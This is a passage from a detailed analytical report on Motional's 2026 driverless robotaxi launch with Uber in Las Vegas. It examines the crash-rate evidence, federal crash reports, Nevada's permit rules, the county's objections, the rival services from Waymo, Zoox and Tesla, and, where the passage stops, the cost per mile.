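Most of the miles are also old. EMobility+ reported in April 2022 that Motional had driven over 2 million miles without an at-fault incident. Around the time of the December 2026 launch, Motional reported over 2.6 million miles of supervised road testing. If both figures measure the same thing, the fleet added only about 600,000 miles in more than four and a half years, including some miles driven before the 2024 pause.

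With 600,000 miles and no at-fault crash, the upper bound would be five at-fault crashes per million miles. If only 200,000 of those miles used software close to the present version, the bound would be 15 per million. Even that assumes there were no at-fault crashes in the recent miles, and Motional gives the 2.6 million figure on its safety page without repeating its claim of no at-fault crashes.

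The term "at-fault" excludes some crashes that the software may have helped to cause. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, that driver will usually get the blame. In the CW-Net tests, the experimental planner did make the car stop for a vehicle that did not exist. The self-assessment doesn't define "at-fault" or explain who decided which incidents qualified.

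Deaths are far too rare for any of this mileage to be informative. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, Motional would need

3 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a single death. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million. If 20 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 1.1 million miles a year and take nearly 230 years to reach 250 million. No small robotaxi service can establish before launch, or for a long time afterwards, that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

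### What the federal crash reports contain

Crash reports to the federal government are a partial check on Motional's own statistics. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required self-driving companies to report crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order applies if the driving system was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or property damage above a certain amount.

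Federal rules require companies to report these crashes regardless of who caused them, even if an operator took the wheel two seconds before the impact. Both requirements make the federal data stricter than Motional's count of at-fault incidents.

Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an unofficial tracker, matches the federal reports with lists of known fleets and has found 2,686. Of the 50 most recent, from June and July 2026, 35 came from Waymo, eight from Avride, four from Tesla and three from Zoox. None came from Motional. (All eight Avride reports involve Hyundai Ioniq 5s, so anyone who searches for the model alone could mistake them for Motional's.)

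Motional was carrying Uber passengers with operators aboard in those months, so the absence of reports is mildly encouraging, but it isn't surprising for such a small fleet. If Motional drove 50,000 miles in the two months and would normally have one reportable crash per 100,000 miles, there was a 61% chance of no report. The tracker may also have missed cars that are not on its lists, and the 50 reports don't rule out earlier Motional crashes. The reports also don't cover the driverless service, which had not begun.

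Even complete crash data would not be enough to calculate Motional's crash rate, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. The agency warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for mileage. Companies can also ask it to withhold three of the most useful facts for judging whether the software was to blame: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

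Raw counts can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. Of the 50 recent reports, 18 list a speed of 0 miles an hour, which suggests that in many cases somebody else hit a stationary car. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, describes a similar problem with California's data. The state requires a report for property damage of any amount, so the records include scrapes that human drivers would not normally report to the police.

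NHTSA staff are cautious about the crash data. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes by what the vehicles were doing beforehand. Espeland (2026) analysed the same number of crashes, from July 2021 to June 2025, but presents the results as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims. Such analyses can show which situations lead to crashes, but comparing the cars with human drivers also requires mileage data.

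### How Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so such a comparison is possible. In 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. They took crashes from reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and calculated how often human drivers crash in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

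Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). At intersections, they had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles in which anyone reported an injury (87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types studied showed a statistically significant increase.

The study's researchers work for Waymo, and human crash data require corrections because people do not report every crash. The first interval is also wide, which shows that even 56.7 million miles can establish little about rare events. But outsiders can check the mileage and the crashes against public data, which makes the study much stronger evidence than a safety case or a count of at-fault incidents.

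The Waymo study's findings don't carry over to Motional. The study covers other cities. Both companies combine cameras, radar and lidar with large trained models, but the models learned from different data, and Waymo has had more opportunity to find its models' mistakes because its cars have driven far more miles without a human at the wheel. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used the same three kinds of sensor, and California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

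In a single paragraph, Motional's self-assessment mentions its own 2 million miles and other companies' evidence of lower crash rates. A careless reader might conclude that the crash-rate evidence covers Motional too.

At 1.1 million miles a year, Motional would need more than 50 years to match the mileage in Waymo's study, but it could have evidence on injury crashes much sooner. If human drivers on the same streets had four injury crashes per million miles, then by the formula above, 750,000 driverless miles without one would be enough to show that Motional's cars were probably no worse. Twenty cars that each drove 150 miles a day would cover that distance in about eight months. People outside the company could do this calculation only if Motional published its driverless mileage.

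### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics object that the same company sets the standard, collects the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. Federal law does not require Motional to publish a self-assessment, and no federal regulator approves the contents, so Motional can choose what to include. Its 2026 edition is about 25 pages long and contains one statement about the cars' crash record.

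Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls for oversight based on mandatory incident reporting and supports extending the federal reporting order by three years. IIHS pointed out in an April 2026 letter to NHTSA that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Without it, the public would depend even more on what companies chose to release.

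The companies reply that they understand their own systems best and already do more than the law requires. Their argument has some merit. TÜV SÜD's *AV Permit for Motional* notes that American law did not require third-party review before testing when Motional volunteered for its first 18-month assessment. Zoox published its safety case framework in 2026 to build public trust. Uber argues that its partners know their operations best and must remain responsible for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

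The companies' better argument is that nobody can measure a driverless crash rate until driverless cars have driven a lot of miles. A regulator that demanded 250 million death-free miles in advance would in effect ban robotaxis. The decision to go driverless therefore has to rest on simulation, track tests, supervised driving and engineering judgement, and a safety case is a sensible way to organise these. Starting with a small fleet, as Motional did, also limits the harm if the judgement is wrong.

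But this argument justifies relying on a safety case only until better evidence is available. Once the cars carry passengers without a human at the wheel, every mile adds to a crash record that outsiders could check, and there seems to be no good reason to keep the mileage private. Publishing the crash record wouldn't take much extra work, since Uber already asks partners in its guidelines to send it monthly reports of collisions, traffic citations and complaints.

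## The permits the service needs

A driverless ride-hailing service in Las Vegas needs up to four approvals, none of which involves a driving test. The carmaker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) registers the vehicle, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) allows a company to sell rides. Clark County, which runs the airport, decides whether the service can pick up passengers there. These authorities look mainly at equipment, paperwork and insurance, and none of them required the reviews by TÜV SÜD, Hyundai and Uber.

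### Federal standards

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights, seat belts and how well the body protects people in a crash. The manufacturer certifies its own cars and attaches a label to each one. NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale, but it can test cars afterwards and order a recall if it finds a problem.

Uber describes Motional's Ioniq 5 as among the first Level 4-capable cars certified to federal safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber And Motional Launch Commercial Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026). This certification is the manufacturer's statement about the car, not federal approval of the driving system. It indicates that the brakes are strong enough, but not that the software will apply them when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

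Some of the standards assume a human driver. If a rule specifies how the brakes must respond when the driver presses the pedal, a car without a pedal can't comply, however well it stops. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it doesn't meet several standards, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026). NHTSA gave Zoox a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles nationwide, and Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026. Motional's car has the usual controls, even if nobody uses them, so it can meet the standards as written. It therefore needs no exemption and isn't subject to the 2,500-vehicle cap.

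A driverless car needs a federal exemption if it has no steering wheel, but not merely because it has no driver. Zoox's exemption concerns the missing controls, so it doesn't show that Zoox's software drives better than Motional's. If Motional's next vehicle has no steering wheel, Motional will need an exemption too, unless the standards have changed by then.

### Registration with the DMV

Chapter 482A of Nevada's statutes, *Autonomous Vehicles*, sets the conditions for self-driving cars on the state's roads. The DMV can't register one without the federal label. The car must be able to obey traffic laws and to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails. A Level 4 or 5 car that can do this may drive with nobody aboard.

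The statute defines that condition as a reasonably safe state, which can be a complete stop, but does not specify where the car should stop. It is debatable whether the robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road in Wuhan would have met this definition.

The DMV's regulations, also titled *Autonomous Vehicles*, let the carmaker or the developer of the driving system certify that it meets these conditions, or use a licensed certification facility instead. The facility must post a $500,000 bond, but its operator vouches for its own expertise. The DMV reviews the company's documents and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements, according to a set of its slides. Neither the statute nor the regulations require an examiner to ride in the car, so Motional's software doesn't have to pass a driving test like the one a teenager takes to get a Nevada licence.

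The DMV can approve testing quickly. In September 2025 it processed Tesla's application to test self-driving cars and sent the certificate and number plates on the same day, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The approval covered only testing, so Tesla still needed the NTA's permission to open a robotaxi service.

Certification is based on make, model and year, so a new version of the driving software doesn't seem to need a new certificate, even though it can change how the car drives much more than a new model year does. Motional could probably have rebuilt its driving system around large neural networks without the DMV examining the change. Outsiders can't check what Motional submitted, or when, because the DMV keeps the documents confidential.

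The DMV is the only Nevada authority that can regulate self-driving technology, but the statute bars it from adding its own requirements for testing or operation. The largest fine it can impose is $2,500. Nevada would probably need a new law to require a driving test.

### The network company permit

A registered car may drive on the road, but a company needs an Autonomous Vehicle Network Company permit to sell rides in it. The Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (Chapter 706B) defines such a company as an entity that "for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous vehicle". So the business that matches riders with cars needs the permit, whether or not it builds the cars or writes their software.

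Under the NTA's regulations, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, an applicant describes its service, fares, managers and technology in general terms and supplies its insurance policy. It must inspect every car, or have someone else do so, before the car carries passengers and at least once a year afterwards. It then confirms in an affidavit that the car meets the requirements, and the NTA can issue a windscreen decal.

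NTA staff may inspect a working robotaxi at any time, but only for its markings and decals. The regulations forbid them to use such an inspection to check whether the car complies with chapter 482A, which contains the rules on self-driving. The agency responsible for the self-driving technology relies on certificates rather than street inspections.

The permit holder needs insurance of at least $1.5 million per crash. Nevada requires $5 million from anyone who tests a self-driving car. It is surprising that the requirement is lower for a service that carries the public, although the two sums aren't perfectly comparable because the statute doesn't define the testing figure per crash.

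The insurance requirement and the duty to report crashes to the NTA also apply only from the moment the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger gets out. If a robotaxi drops somebody at a casino and hits a parked van before the company accepts another request, neither rule covers the crash. The DMV's special reporting rule doesn't cover it either, because that rule applies to testing. Ordinary insurance and accident rules still apply, and the company would have to report a serious enough crash to NHTSA.

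The NTA's crash reports are not very informative. They give the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average payments for injuries and for property damage, because they are meant to show whether the insurance minimum is high enough. The statute doesn't require them to include mileage or the causes of crashes. The reports are confidential, and the NTA gives the legislature only aggregated figures, by 1 December each year.

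A company's first report is due seven months after it gets its permit. For a permit issued after the NTA's August 2026 decision, the report would be due in late March 2027 at the earliest, so the figures may not reach the legislature until December 2027. If the NTA pools several companies' crashes, outsiders will not be able to tell which were Motional's.

The NTA can revoke a permit or impose fines of up to $100,000 for wilful violations that endanger the public, but only if the danger is unrelated to chapter 482A. Its regulations also allow it to suspend any permit for up to 60 days over a threat to public safety. If robotaxis began running red lights, the NTA could probably suspend the company's permit under these regulations, though the company might argue that the problem was for the DMV to handle.

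### The decision of 20 August 2026

At a meeting on 20 August, the commissioners of the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) unanimously approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and a company called Aviari Services. Together with the earlier permits that Gioino describes, this gives the following ceilings for Las Vegas:

| Company | Decision | Maximum number of cars | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | First permit, 2025 | 65 | Free rides only |
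| Zoox | Amended permit, July 2026 | 100 | Paid rides allowed |
| Tesla | Interim permit, summer 2026 | 10 | A corridor along the Strip, up to 45 mph, with human supervision |
| Tesla | 20 August 2026 | 5,000 | Ceiling for the first 12 months |
| Waymo | 20 August 2026 | 1,000 | Ceiling for the first 12 months |
| Aviari Services | 20 August 2026 | 1,000 | Ceiling for the first 12 months |

Tesla's limit rose from 10 cars to 5,000 within weeks, and the increase was not based on its performance with the first ten. The day before the meeting, Gioino reported that there was still no word on when Tesla's rides would start.

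The high limits on fleet size mostly reflect what the companies asked and paid for. The limits that the Nevada Transportation Authority approved match the requests listed in its *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). The application fee is $6,000 for up to 100 cars, $60,000 for up to 1,000 and $300,000 for up to 5,000, which works out to $60 a car if a company uses its full allowance.

They are also poor forecasts. Dnistran reports in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* that Tesla's representatives told the meeting they would be very happy to deploy up to 2,500 cars in the next year. Motional's fewer than two dozen cars would have fallen well within the cheapest fee band.

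After approval, NTA staff had to verify that each company had met the conditions before it could start. These include insurance, inspection documents, fares filed in advance, information about the customer app, and rules on accessibility and discrimination. The companies must also give first responders an emergency contact who is available 24 hours a day.

Another condition comes closer to regulating the driving. A company needs the NTA's approval before it changes its service area, operational design domain or operating parameters. The NTA can't examine Motional's planner, but it could refuse to let the cars use a motorway or run longer hours.

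Each company also has to start operating within 120 days of receiving its permit. If Aviari received its permit on the day of the vote, the deadline was 18 December, 16 days after Motional's driverless launch. The rule may have given Uber another reason to launch before the end of the year. That reason would have been weaker if the permit came later or if supervised rides counted as operating. They might well count, because Nevada calls a car "fully autonomous" if its driving system is designed for Level 4 or 5, even with an operator behind the wheel.

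The NTA's figures are the ones to use for the ceilings approved in August, and they add up to 7,000 cars. Some press reports, such as *Nevada Clears Tesla* (Prior, 2026), put the total at 8,000. Zoox's permit doesn't explain the difference, since it adds only 100 cars and Prior's headline names just Tesla, Uber and Waymo. Counting Uber and Aviari as two companies with 1,000 cars each would give 8,000, but that is only a guess at the cause of the error.

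### Whose permit covers Motional's rides

Aviari Services is a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber, according to the August agenda and the Nevada Transportation Authority's *2026 Public Notices* (2026). Dnistran reports that Uber will use cars from Motional and Zoox under the new permit. This arrangement fits the law because Uber takes the booking and connects the rider to the car. Motional's paid driverless rides very probably run under Aviari's permit, with Motional supplying the cars and the driving.

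The NTA's records do not quite prove this. Neither the agenda entry nor the notice for Aviari mentions Motional. The notices from February to mid-August 2026 list no network company application from Motional, but Motional could hold an older permit, because the permit regulations have been in force since August 2018.

It is also unclear which permit covered the supervised service that began in March. That service was already commercial and used Level 4-capable cars, but the NTA did not publish notice of Aviari's application until July. Uber's ordinary ride-hailing permit may have covered those rides, with the operator counting as the driver, or another network company permit may have.

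A passenger on the December service could probably identify the permit holder and the network company. The car must display the permit holder's name or an approved symbol on the outside, and either a placard inside or the receipt must name the network company.

It matters who holds the permit because the holder is responsible to the NTA for insurance, inspections and crash reports. If Aviari holds it, the NTA deals with a subsidiary of Uber rather than with Motional, whose software drives the cars. By law, the network company's inspection must ensure that each car functions properly and safely. Uber doesn't verify the functional safety of its partners' cars, so Aviari presumably relies on Motional for this.

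### The airport and Clark County's complaint

The NTA-approved area includes Harry Reid International Airport, but a company can't serve the airport until the Clark County Department of Aviation agrees. State law lets an airport require its own permit, charge a fee and set other conditions.

Elsewhere, local governments have much less power. They can require an ordinary business licence, but they can't charge robotaxi companies special taxes or fees, make them get a local operating permit, or impose rules that don't apply to all drivers.

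The county is unhappy with this. A spokesperson told Gioino that it does not authorise robotaxis on its roads but is "directly impacted" by them, and named the fire department, business licensing and the airport. For example, if a robotaxi stopped across the entrance to a fire station, county firefighters would have to deal with it. The county could enforce a no-stopping rule for all drivers, but it could not limit the number of robotaxis, ban only robotaxis from that street, or require companies to report how often their cars block traffic.

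The county has no formal say in a permit's terms, so the complaint seems fair. Like anyone else, it can still file a protest against an application or speak for three minutes at the meeting. The emergency contact that the commissioners required should also help the county's fire crews.

Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the state department that includes the NTA, defends the state's framework as a clear process for innovation that keeps regulatory oversight, and he supports reviewing the rules as the companies grow. He did not respond directly to the county's complaint. There is, however, a good practical case for a single regulator. Most of the Strip is in unincorporated Clark County, while downtown belongs to the City of Las Vegas, so an ordinary ride can cross from one jurisdiction into the other. If each set its own fleet cap and operating hours, a robotaxi might become illegal partway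 through a trip. A local government could also use its permits to protect existing taxi companies from competition.

This is a reason to have one permit, but it doesn't justify leaving the county out of the decision. The NTA could remain the only regulator but be required to consult the county before raising a fleet ceiling, or to share reports of crashes and blocked roads with the county. The county can probably cope with Motional's present fleet without such a rule. But the NTA has already approved a total of 7,100 cars, and chapter 706B does not require it to ask the fire department whether the department could handle that many.

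## The Las Vegas service from March to December 2026

Motional's cars began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas in March 2026, with an operator behind the wheel. Operators were still in the cars when Nevada's commissioners voted on the permits in August. Motional removed them on 2 December, keeping the promise it made in January, but the driverless service has fewer than two dozen cars and runs ten hours a day in selected parts of the city. Waymo and Zoox had already opened driverless services there.

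### From employee rides to an empty driver's seat

Motional first tested the service with its own employees, who took rides from late 2025 with an operator in the car. Employees can tell the engineers directly about a harsh stop or a badly chosen pick-up spot, and an awkward ride doesn't lose the company a customer. But they also know how the car works, so their rides can't show whether a tourist would find it outside a crowded casino and know how to start the trip. Motional has not published how many of these rides there were or what it changed because of them.

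Tests without an operator overlapped with the employee rides, and Major took one such ride in December 2025. Only these tests could show how the car, its automatic stops and the remote agents worked together when nobody aboard could take over. Motional reports more than 1 million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, but according to AiSeek, it has not disclosed how many of those miles its cars drove with nobody inside.

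Reports also differ on when the count of a million miles began. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, counts them from the start of the Uber pilot in 2022, while Focal News' launch-day report links them to Motional's time in the city since the company was founded in 2020. Either way, many of the miles probably predate the current software.

Motional opened the service to the public on 13 March 2026, again with operators. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026) called this a relaunch because Motional and Uber had started a similar service in late 2022. *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) presented the supervised phase as a way to "capture customer feedback". The companies also say they used their partnership to improve pick-ups, drop-offs, routes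 and the passenger experience in dense traffic.

This phase lasted almost nine months, and very little is known about its results. In March, Motional (2026) reported more than 130,000 autonomous rides in its early pilot programmes. In December, Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) gave the same figure, again for earlier pilots, so it probably excludes the supervised rides of 2026. Motional thought the results good enough to remove the operator, but outsiders have no count of those rides, operator takeovers or rider complaints, so they cannot tell whether the decision was close.

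*Motional Robotaxi Ride in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026), published at the end of September, includes videos of a supervised trip filmed by a rider, Fabian Vihl, and pictures of the app and the cabin screen. It does not describe how well the car drove. Even a very favorable account would have been weak evidence, because an operator was there to deal with any problems.

The driverless stage, now only days old, is the first test of the whole service with paying customers and nobody at the wheel. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reported on launch day that no independent record of the driverless rides existed yet. A crash might not become widely known right away, because federal crash data usually come out in batches, weeks after the event.

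### A driverless trip from request to drop-off

Suppose a visitor staying at Resorts World, a casino hotel on the Strip, wants to go downtown for dinner at seven in the evening. Uber (2026) described the basic steps in March, and Dnistran, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, describes the December version:

1. She requests an UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric. She can't order a robotaxi directly, but Uber is more likely to send one if she has opted in under "Ride Preferences" in the app's settings.
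2. If Uber matches her with a robotaxi, the app notifies her. She can accept it or switch to a human driver.
3. She follows the car on a live map. When it arrives at the hotel's pick-up zone, she unlocks it with the app.
4. Recorded announcements welcome her and remind her to close the doors and fasten her seat belt. She then starts the trip from the app or a touchscreen. The text and announcements are available in English, Spanish, French and Korean.
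5. During the ride, a screen shows the route and what the sensors have detected, such as traffic lights, cones, cyclists and pedestrians. She can adjust the temperature and fan or play music without advertisements.
6. If she needs help, she can reach a person through the Uber app or the car's screen.
7. The car stops at a drop-off point downtown and she gets out.

The screen may reassure her more than it should, because it shows that the car has detected a cyclist but not whether the planner is responding to the cyclist. The operator in the CW-Net tests wrongly assumed that the planner was responding.

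Without an operator, passengers also have to notice and report more problems themselves. An operator could explain a sudden stop or see that someone was struggling with a seat belt. Remote agents can't see or hear passengers, who have to contact support and describe the problem.

The drop-off may be the hardest part to get right. A human driver can ask whether the next corner will do, or wait half a minute for a delivery van to leave. The March announcements do not cover what happens if the chosen spot is blocked or the rider wants to get out early. The car can presumably request help from a remote agent when the spot is blocked, as it does when a lane is blocked.

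### Price, pick-up points and hours

Nam and Uber both report that a robotaxi ride costs the same as a ride with a human driver, so riders have no financial reason to choose a robotaxi. The equal price helps Motional reach people who would never have downloaded a robotaxi company's app. According to TechSpot, Major told The New York Times that the aim was to offer rides "in an ordinary way, the way that they're used to already".

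The most specific list of pick-up points dates from March:

- the ride-hailing zones at Resorts World and at Encore, part of the Wynn resort
- the Westgate resort, which is in Motional's announcement but not in Uber's
- the kerbside downtown
- the Town Square shopping district near the airport.

At the time, David Carroll, Motional's vice president of commercialization, spoke of "hundreds" of places where the cars could pick up or drop off riders. Accounts of the December service instead list types of places: casino pick-up zones on the Strip, downtown venues, and shopping and community districts. Focal News reports that the cars run throughout the Resort Corridor, the area around the Strip. AiSeek reports selected Strip locations, which fits better with a service built around casino pick-up zones, since a car may be able to drive past a hotel but not pick anyone up there.

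The service excludes highways and the airport. Motional's cars have driven in highway traffic with an operator, including on a Tech Brew reporter's ride in January, so the exclusion does not mean that the software cannot drive on highways. Faults are more dangerous on highways, though. A gentle stop takes about 30 metres from 30 miles an hour and about 140 metres from 65, and a car that stops in its lane is at much greater risk of a serious rear-end collision.

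The exclusion also makes some trips slower. Between downtown and Town Square, a human driver would often take Interstate 15, while a Motional car has to use streets with traffic lights. Uber might not offer a robotaxi for such a trip, or the rider might see the arrival time and choose another ride.

The airport is a bigger loss for a service aimed at visitors, many of whom take their first and last rides there. Motional would need Clark County's agreement to serve the airport, and it is unclear whether the company has asked. Zoox began carrying passengers between the airport and the Strip in September, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

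Motional's cars are available from noon to 10 p.m. every day, Dnistran reports, or 70 of the 168 hours in a week. In early December, the sun sets in Las Vegas at about 4:30 p.m., so more than half of the cars' shift is after sunset. But they don't run in the small hours, when drunk pedestrians are probably most common on the Strip. The timetable could reflect a limit of the software, or just the shifts of the remote agents and depot staff.

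Dnistran reports "a handful" of cars at launch, and AiSeek reports fewer than two dozen on the app. Motional's whole fleet is larger because it includes test cars, so any figure in the hundreds is not the number of cars an Uber customer can hail. If 20 cars each completed two trips an hour, they would give 400 rides in a ten-hour day, in a city that receives about 40 million visitors a year. Most people who request an Uber there will not get a Motional car, even if they have opted in.

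### The January promise against the result

Awan (2026), in *Motional to launch fully driverless Level 4 robotaxis in Las Vegas*, reported that Motional had promised in January to start a fully driverless commercial robotaxi service in Las Vegas by the end of 2026.

On the available evidence, the service is fully driverless. Launch reports agree that no safety operator sits at the wheel. Motional's definition of "driverless" also rules out a steward in the passenger seat, but it allows remote agents, who only advise the car.

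The support cars are a more serious complication. Motional's plan for emergency services had staff following each driverless car on the Strip. That would still meet the definition, because the staff are in another vehicle, but each car would still have a human accompanying it. Neither Nam nor Dnistran mentions support cars, which makes it a little more likely that Motional has dropped them, though the reporters may well not have known to ask.

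The service is also commercial, since passengers pay ordinary Uber fares and anyone with the app can be matched. That had been true since March, but the paid rides became driverless only in December. TechSpot describes the launch as Hyundai's and Motional's first commercial autonomous ride service, which is right only if supervised services don't count.

The third term is the loosest because serving a few districts, without the airport or highways, is enough to count as a service in Las Vegas. Motional never promised to cover the whole metropolitan area. It met the deadline 29 days early.

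Motional kept its promise, which it had failed to do in 2023, and removing the operator was the hardest part. The launch is much weaker evidence that Motional is on track to run a large service, because the January plan set no minimum for cars, hours, rides or streets.

### The other robotaxis in Las Vegas

Waymo and Zoox were both charging for driverless rides in Las Vegas before Motional removed its operators. Tesla has permission for a large fleet, but its website still lists Las Vegas among its next destinations, according to TechSpot. Modern Robotics & A.I. seems to be wrong that Motional shares the Strip with Tesla and that Waymo is still planning a commercial service there. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai robotaxi*, describes a three-way race between Waymo, Zoox and Motional, and Dnistran also counts two rivals to Motional.

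| | Motional | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rides | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Paid rides | 13 March 2026 | September 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Not yet |
| Driverless or supervised | Supervised until 2 December 2026, then driverless | Driverless | Driverless | No public service |
| Area | Parts of the Strip, downtown and shopping districts | The Strip up to Sahara Avenue, and parts of Spring Valley and Winchester | The Strip, downtown, the Arts District and the airport | None yet |
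| Cars in service | Fewer than two dozen | A few dozen at launch | Unclear; its own permit allows 100 | None |
| Booking app | Uber only | Waymo | Zoox, and Uber since 16 November | None yet |

(Motional's dates are for its present service with Uber. Its earlier ones, with Lyft and then Uber, were also supervised.)

Waymo opened its Las Vegas service to the public gradually. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) reported that the cars were available to the general public from 14 September. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (商傳媒, 2026), the service began by invitation and was due to open fully within one or two months. More than 100,000 people had expressed interest. The two accounts are compatible if Waymo invited members of the public in batches.

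The same report puts Waymo's area at about 24 miles, presumably square miles. Most of Waymo's Las Vegas cars are Ojais, new electric vans with the company's sixth-generation driving system.

Waymo launched in Las Vegas with a few dozen cars, according to Haberler's *Waymo, Las Vegas'ta halka açık robotaksi hizmetini başlatıyor* (2026), a Turkish news report. Waymo had more than 4,000 cars at the time, so it put only around 1% of its fleet there. Since the market leader also started small, a small launch is not a sign that a company's software is weak. But Waymo has a large fleet and long driverless experience in other cities, while Motional's Las Vegas cars are its entire driverless service.

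The information on Zoox's service area comes from the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026), which also reports that riders can still book through Zoox's own app. Zoox's passengers sit facing one another, so the ride feels less like an ordinary taxi ride than a trip in Motional's Ioniq 5 does.

Tesla could also start service soon. Nevada requires it to start within 120 days of receiving its permit, so the deadline is 18 December if it received the permit on the day of the August vote.

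On 3 December, the day after the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, acknowledged to reporters that the group trails Tesla and Chinese cars in autonomous driving. He blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers, and expected the group to catch up in about two years, as Nam reports. Chung was talking about the whole group, which also sells driver assistance in ordinary cars. In Las Vegas, Motional has opened before Tesla, but Waymo and Zoox are ahead of both.

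### How Uber sends riders to both Motional and Zoox

Uber stopped building its own robotaxis and now tries to get other companies' cars onto its app. *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) describes a strategy in which developers compete to make the best car while Uber handles the customers, bookings, dispatch and payments. Uber has more than 30 autonomous partners, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). That number includes makers of delivery robots and drones, and some partners have no commercial service yet.

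Uber never gave Motional exclusive access to its Las Vegas customers. It signed a deal with Zoox in the same week in March that Motional's supervised cars appeared on the app, according to Insurance Journal. Zoox's cars joined the app on 16 November, 16 days before Motional's went driverless. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes Las Vegas as the first American city where Uber customers can get driverless cars from two companies.

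A rider can't choose between the two. The setting in Ride Preferences raises the odds of an autonomous car, whoever makes it. Some requests rule out Motional from the start:

- A customer who picks Wait & Save, a cheaper category with a longer wait, might get a Zoox but not a Motional car, because Motional's cars aren't in that category.
- A request at 11 p.m. comes too late for Motional.
- A trip to the airport is outside Motional's area.

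It is unclear how Uber chooses between Motional and Zoox when both have a suitable car nearby. It could send the closest car or favour the partner that costs it less. The rule matters a great deal to Motional, which has no consumer app and gets all its public riders from Uber. Motional's cars could sit idle on a busy evening if Uber sent Zoox cars first, whereas Zoox could still take bookings through its own app if Uber favoured Motional.

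In return, Uber makes a very small fleet usable. Suppose 100 people within Motional's area request a ride in an hour and its cars can take 40. If Motional offered rides only through its own app, the other 60 would have to wait or give up, and many might not try again. On Uber, they get a human driver, often without knowing they could have been offered a robotaxi. Human drivers also cover severe weather. Choi reports that this is one reason Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, still considers them essential.

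This arrangement will make Motional's results harder to compare with those of Uber's human drivers. The robotaxis carry willing passengers on slower streets between noon and 10 p.m. Human drivers take all other trips, including those on highways and after midnight. If the robotaxis have fewer crashes per mile, part of the difference could come from their easier trips. A fair comparison would use only human-driven trips on the same streets at the same times, which Uber could identify from its booking records.

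Uber's partnerships also affect where the cars can stop. Technopolis News reports that Uber and Zoox have a multi-year agreement with MGM Resorts, which runs many of the largest hotels on the Strip, to work on pick-up points and signs for robotaxi passengers. None of the three resorts that Motional named in March belongs to MGM. Motional may be able to use the new pick-up points as another Uber partner, but if MGM reserved them for Zoox, Motional could not use some of the busiest hotel forecourts in the city.

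Waymo's customers in Austin and Atlanta book its cars through Uber, which also cleans and maintains them, but in Las Vegas Waymo uses its own app and competes with Uber for passengers. Motional can't currently choose between these arrangements, because it would first have to build an app and persuade people to install it.

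## Costs, fleet growth and the work of Las Vegas drivers

Motional's rides cost the same as rides with Uber's human drivers, so Motional can make money only if a driverless car is cheaper to run than one with a driver. Removing the operator saves a wage, but the company still pays for sensors, remote agents and people to clean and charge the cars. Motional does not publish its cost per mile. On plausible assumptions, a busy car might just cover its own running costs, but the company as a whole loses about $1 million a day. The launch fleet is too small to noticeably affect drivers' incomes, but a few thousand robotaxis could take a large share of their work.

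### What a driverless mile costs

On a good day, one Motional car might run for the service's full ten hours and complete 20 trips of five miles each, for a total of 100 paid miles. It would also drive 50 miles empty to reach riders and travel to and from the depot.

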